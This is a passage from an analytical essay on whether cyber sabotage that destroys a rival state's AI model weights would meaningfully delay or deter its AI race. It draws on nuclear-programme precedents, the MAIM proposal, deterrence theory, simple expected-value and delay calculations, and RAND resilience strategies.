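Braut-Hegghammer's distinction between advanced and early programmes also applies to AI projects. A leading developer that has trained a model at full size resembles a state that has mastered enrichment. A newcomer that received its only model from a partner and has never trained a large one would be more like Syria. Losing the weights might end the newcomer's effort unless the partner helped again.

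Nuclear programmes are a weaker guide to how an attack would affect a state's determination to continue an AI project. After the 1981 attack, Iraq made its programme secret and, on Reiter's figures, gave it 25 times as much money. A state whose AI project had lost its weights would probably keep better-protected copies and reveal less about its work. It might not be able to increase spending nearly as much, because leading AI projects already cost billions of dollars. Beyond a certain point, more money also can't shorten a training run. An attack could still turn a commercial project into a national one.

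### Why months matter more in AI

Leaving out Syria, the estimated delays from the four attacks range from almost none to 15 years. None is a good estimate of how long retraining a model would take, because they reflect the time needed to make machines, obtain materials and rebuild damaged sites, while retraining time depends mainly on computation and available chips.

Delay also reduces the value of an AI model more than that of a first nuclear bomb. A first bomb would give Iran much the same deterrent in 2028 as in 2027, even if other countries improved their own bombs in the meantime. An AI model's value depends much more on what rivals have. If the best score on Epoch AI's index kept rising by 14 points a year, it would rise by about 7.5 points during a recovery of six and a half months, so a replacement that matched the lost model would be well behind the frontier by the time it was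 ready.

A short delay to a nuclear programme can matter if something else stops the programme before it recovers. Reiter quotes Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, who argues that the Osirak raid kept Iraq from having a bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991, and that the inspections and sanctions that followed stopped it from ever building one. Reiter doubts this because he thinks Iraq would have had no bomb by 1991 even without the raid. But Pollack's reasoning could apply to an AI project if a rival automated its own research first. Almost ten years passed between the raid and the war, while an AI project with a four-month lead could lose it before it finished retraining.

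## Whether a delay of months would deter a state

A state can decide to race even if it knows that a delay of a few months might make it lose the lead. Deterrence means discouraging an act by making it seem less worthwhile. Deterrence by denial works by making the act likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment works by threatening harm that outweighs the gain. For example, sending weapons to Taiwan makes a Chinese invasion more likely to fail, while threatening sanctions means that even a successful invasion would be expensive.

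In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis applies this distinction to MAIM, classing sabotage of a dangerous AI project as denial and attacks on targets unrelated to AI as punishment. He notes that threats of denial tend to carry less risk of escalation, but may be too weak unless they make failure almost certain. Destroying a project's weights would be denial only until the project trained a replacement, which would probably take about six and a half months, so failure would be far from certain.

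### Seven conditions

Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Here the deterrer is the state making the threat and the target is the state developing AI.

1. The target can't do the unwanted thing without crossing a red line.
2. The deterrer can tell when the target crosses it.
3. The deterrer can explain clearly where the line is.
4. The target believes the deterrer is able to carry out the threat.
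5. The target believes the deterrer is willing to carry it out.
6. The threatened cost is greater than the target's expected gain.
7. The target pays enough attention to costs and benefits.

He thinks MAIM's main problem is setting the red line for an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest drawing it at fully automated AI research, but a state could approach that in many small steps, none big enough to justify an attack. Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research is an example, since it's hard to pick a day when a rival should have acted. A model can also gain abilities after training, when developers give it better tools.

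A state trying to deter a rival's AI project has to monitor that project from abroad. Abecassis's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge in their proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to allow inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state can't make a convincing threat over a red line it can't yet monitor.

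Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. But nuclear threats are an unusual case. Leaders take even a small chance of a catastrophic loss seriously, as Karl Mueller of RAND points out in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A delay of a few months is much less frightening, so a state has more reason to test where the line is.

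A threat to destroy weights is also hard to make believable. The deterrer probably doesn't know how many copies the target has, though the target does. A government that trusts its backups won't fear the threat, even if those backups are vulnerable. The deterrer could prove its ability by showing how it would attack, but then the target would fix the weakness. Past cyberattacks don't make the threat much more convincing. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, notes that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, which have rarely had broad and lasting strategic results.

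A state might be much more willing to destroy an AI project's data than to attack its sites physically, because destroying data needn't kill anyone. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney lists six possible types of attack, from cyberattacks to nuclear detonations high above the United States, and thinks the severe ones are far less likely.

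### Whether a delay costs more than racing gains

The sixth condition is the hardest to meet with a threat of delay. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), in which Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that halting an AI programme is essentially as bad for a state as losing it to an attack. On that reasoning, the state may as well continue and hope the attack fails or never comes.

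The objection is even stronger if the attack only causes a delay, because a late model is usually worth more than no model. A simple formula shows what would have to change:

value of racing = (1 − p) × value on time + p × (value if late − punishment) − cost of the project

Suppose p, the chance of an attack that delays the project, is 80%, a model that arrives on time is worth 100, the project costs 10, and stopping alone is worth 0. These numbers are invented.

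| What the state expects | Value of racing | Value of stopping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A late model is worth 60 | 58 | 0 | Race |
| A late model is worth only 10 | 18 | 0 | Race |
| A late model is worth 10, and the attacker does another 30 of damage | −6 | 0 | Stop |
| A late model is worth 60, but the rival would also stop, which is worth 65 | 58 | 65 | Stop |

In this example, delay alone doesn't deter the state, even when it's likely and removes most of the model's value. The state stops only if it also faces punishment or has a better alternative. Abecassis expects that MAIM would have to rely on punishment, which he considers far more dangerous because it could escalate out of control.

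Zero is probably too high a value for stopping while a rival continues. *Against racing to AGI* describes the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state's worst outcome is to hold back while its rival races.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race:

- Protecting its project would use up resources it needs for research.
- If rivals tied their threats to an intelligence recursion, the state might choose a less risky method.
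- If it ignored every warning, other states would have good evidence of its intentions and could justify stronger measures.

The first point is fairly weak when applied to weights, because extra copies cost so little. Protecting its data centres would cost a state much more.

The second is more persuasive. A threat of delay can change how a state races if it outweighs the difference in value between two methods, even if it doesn't outweigh the whole gain from racing. Suppose the first row of the table describes a recursion, worth 58 once we allow for the likely attack. A slower method that keeps people in charge is worth only 80 on time and 50 if late, but rivals attack it just 10% of the time. With the same project cost, its expected value is 67, so the state does better by choosing it. This works only if rivals can tell which method the state is using and mostly leave the slower one alone.

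Abecassis accepts that leaders often dislike risk, and that a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter them from racing even if racing looked better on average. But he adds that fear of a rival could instead push them to race, and that a government might let its companies continue because it feared that interfering would lose the race.

A company might be easier to deter than its government, because the company would suffer most of the commercial damage and get little of the military benefit. But a government that wanted the company to continue could promise to cover the loss.

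### Delaney's estimate and the six-month threshold

Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to work as its authors predict, assuming that the United States leads and China makes the threats. He gives three probabilities:

- 70% that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence
- 60% that China would then attack and delay American AI development by at least six months
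- 60% that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25%. They are one analyst's judgements, and changing each by ten percentage points would lower the result to 15% or raise it to 39%.

The 25% is the chance that all three things happen. If the first two happen, American AI development has already been delayed by at least six months, whether or not the United States backs down. Delaney's figures therefore imply a 42% chance of a delay that long. Backing down would mainly affect how long the slowdown lasts.

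A reader who commented on the essay estimated about 60%. Most of the difference comes from the second step, where the reader gave low-level sabotage, such as cyberattacks, a 95% chance but didn't require it to cause a six-month delay. The reader gave direct strikes only a 20% chance. People could therefore agree that sabotage is likely and still disagree about whether MAIM would work.

The next table compares the earlier estimates for lost weights with Delaney's threshold of six months, or about 183 days. It uses the middle estimates except in the last row.

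| What the project loses | What the estimate measures | Time | At least six months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All its models | Time to match the best one | 194 days | Just |
| All its models, but it skips to the next one | Delay to the next model | 14 days | No |
| All its models, and it repeats the best one first | Delay to the next model | 64 days | No |
| All its models and 110 days of training on the next | Delay to the next model | 141 days | No |
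| Everything except staff and chips | Time to match the best model | 8 to 20 months | Yes |

Losing its weights once would probably not delay a state long enough to deter it. The only middle estimate above six months is for the time to match the lost model, and a state racing towards superintelligence cares more about when its next model arrives.

Delaney's threshold also applies to American AI development as a whole, which would be delayed much less than the company that lost its weights. To delay the country by six months, an attacker would probably have to hit several leading companies at once, destroy code and data as well as weights, or attack more than once.

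### If the losses keep coming

Suppose each loss costs a project d months, and the project gets m months of work done before the next one. Its average pace, compared with a project that suffers no losses, is:

pace = m ÷ (m + d)

If d is 4 and m is 12, the project needs 16 months to make a year's progress, so its pace is 75%. The table gives the pace for other values.

| Work done between losses | Each loss costs 1 month | Each loss costs 4 months | Each loss costs 6 months |
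|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 92% | 75% | 67% |
| 6 months | 86% | 60% | 50% |
| 3 months | 75% | 43% | 33% |

At 75% of full speed, the second loss brings the total delay to eight months, which exceeds Delaney's threshold. A rival working at full speed gains three months on the project every year. That might be enough to change who leads, but the project still makes nine months of progress a year, so repeated losses on this scale wouldn't indefinitely keep a state from reaching superintelligence.

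The formula assumes that the work done between losses survives. If a model takes four months to train and the project loses everything every three months, the project never finishes the model. It would have to train smaller models or keep its checkpoints somewhere safe.

Keeping the weights safe shouldn't be difficult. If, after the first loss, the project saved a checkpoint every week to drives that it kept disconnected from networks, another loss of everything online would set it back by half a week of training on average, plus the 31 days needed to secure and restore its systems in the middle estimate. With 12 months between losses, these backups would raise the project's pace from 75% to 91% of normal. Nearly all of the remaining delay would come from security and repair work, which the project might have to do after any serious break-in, even one that destroyed nothing.

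With offline copies, a second total loss of the weights should be far less likely than the first, but the copies aren't a perfect defence. If someone had tampered with the model before the project copied it, the copy would contain the tampering too, so the project would need to keep older copies and test them. An attacker could also target the chips or power supplies instead, which are much harder to duplicate.

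*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises a similar concern about sabotage in general. Each attack uses up a method and gives the defender a reason to improve its security, so attackers might eventually run out of methods that work. The threat of sabotage would then no longer deter. This would probably happen sooner for attacks on weights than for attacks on data centres.

MAIM's defenders want projects to stay somewhat vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against protecting their AI development in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. Asking a project to give up its backups would demand much more, because backups also protect against fires and mistakes. A rival also couldn't check compliance, since a copy is easy to hide.

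### When a state might attack first

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, could lead to preventive war. A state fights a preventive war because it expects to be in a worse position later. Based on three scenarios, they conclude that such a war is unlikely, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

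One plausible reason is that a state with a monopoly would have less to fear from retaliation. But destroying a follower's weights might do little to preserve the monopoly if the follower could switch to a good open-weight model.

Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than its actual capabilities. The newsletter Import AI, discussing a later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, says the AI race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a desperate state that launched a disastrous war, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel similarly.

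But Mueller also suggests that China might be content to follow closely and put the technology to better use once the Americans had developed it. In that case it would want to steal American research, and sabotage could be counterproductive because China couldn't learn from a model it had destroyed.

A low chance of war doesn't imply a low chance of covert sabotage. Mueller warns that denial works poorly against attacks that take few resources, because an attacker with little to lose may try even if success is very unlikely. Some attacks on AI targets need only a small investment, so good backups might limit the damage from these attacks without deterring them.

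Threatening retaliation may not deter a state either. An attacker that expects to remain hidden has little reason to fear it. A threat to destroy the attacker's models in return may also fail, because a state that is behind in the AI race might willingly lose its own weaker models to destroy the leader's better ones.

### Planning to survive an attack

Several RAND researchers would rather make AI development hard to disrupt than threaten to disrupt it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The goal is to avoid a strategic disaster however the AI race goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The proposal draws on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

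Mazarr makes the comparison with the Cold War more explicit. He argues that peace depended on each side being able to retaliate after a first strike, so neither could gain by striking first. MAIM, in his view, does the opposite by keeping both sides ready to strike at any moment. The target would also have a reason to hurry, because a state that reached superintelligence before the attack came might be able to prevent it. Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, combines four things:

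- formal promises not to attack each other's AI development
- better intelligence about rivals' progress
- enough investment to avoid falling far behind
- wide preparation for attacks and accidents

The disagreement is partly about how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects it to come gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one state complete dominance. If he's right, an attacker would gain little from a delay of a few months, and the target would have time to recover. If progress suddenly accelerates, as defenders of MAIM fear, even the 35 days lost by a project with offline copies could matter a great deal.

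Mueller notes that defences have to be paid for in advance, and that an attacker can choose whichever weak point remains. Copies of the weights are among the cheapest defences, so keeping them would make sense under either strategy. Protecting the chips and the power supply is the expensive part, and copies don't help with that.

### Buying time, and provoking the target

If an attacker only wants time for talks, defences or safety research, causing the delay is enough. It doesn't need to deter the target, so the target's motives matter less.

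The time it gains depends on the other projects in the race:

time gained = the leader's delay or the gap to the next project, whichever is shorter

If the leading project loses five months but another project is one month behind it, the dangerous ability is delayed by only one month. American companies are often about a month apart. To delay the ability by five months, an attacker would have to set back every project within five months of the leader.

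A delay is also useful only if someone uses the time well. Delaney judges a slower race partly by whether the extra time would help researchers solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Destroying a model might set this work back a little, because researchers at that company would lose the system they were studying. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that even if the United States and China somehow made convincing promises not to seek dominance, they might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons.

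Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to an agreement, because states that feel threatened have a reason to accept inspections. Delaney thinks the United States would be more willing to slow down if China also accepted limits, but would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. In the earlier table, an offer to stop together was also enough, without any punishment, to persuade the state to stop.

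Carrying out the threat could make an agreement harder to reach. Mueller warns that attacking a rival's military AI may convince it that the attacker is a danger or is preparing for war. The target might respond as Iraq did after Osirak, by spending more on the project and making it more secret. Suppose an attack delays a project by four months, and its government then provides enough extra chips and staff for it to work 25% faster. The project would make up the lost time in 16 months, and after that it would be further ahead than if it had not been attacked. With a 10% increase in speed, it would need 40 months, and the race might be over by then. If the project also became more secret, rivals would find it harder to see whether it had crossed a red line.

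An attacker could avoid some of this by staying anonymous. Wildeford and Delaney have criticised MAIM partly because states might not know who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this doesn't matter, since the risk of sabotage can deter a state whoever is responsible. But they also say that a state can use early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack is a poor warning because the victim might think it had an accident or blame the wrong country. An attacker that wants its warning understood has to let the victim work out who sent it, and accept the risk of retaliation.
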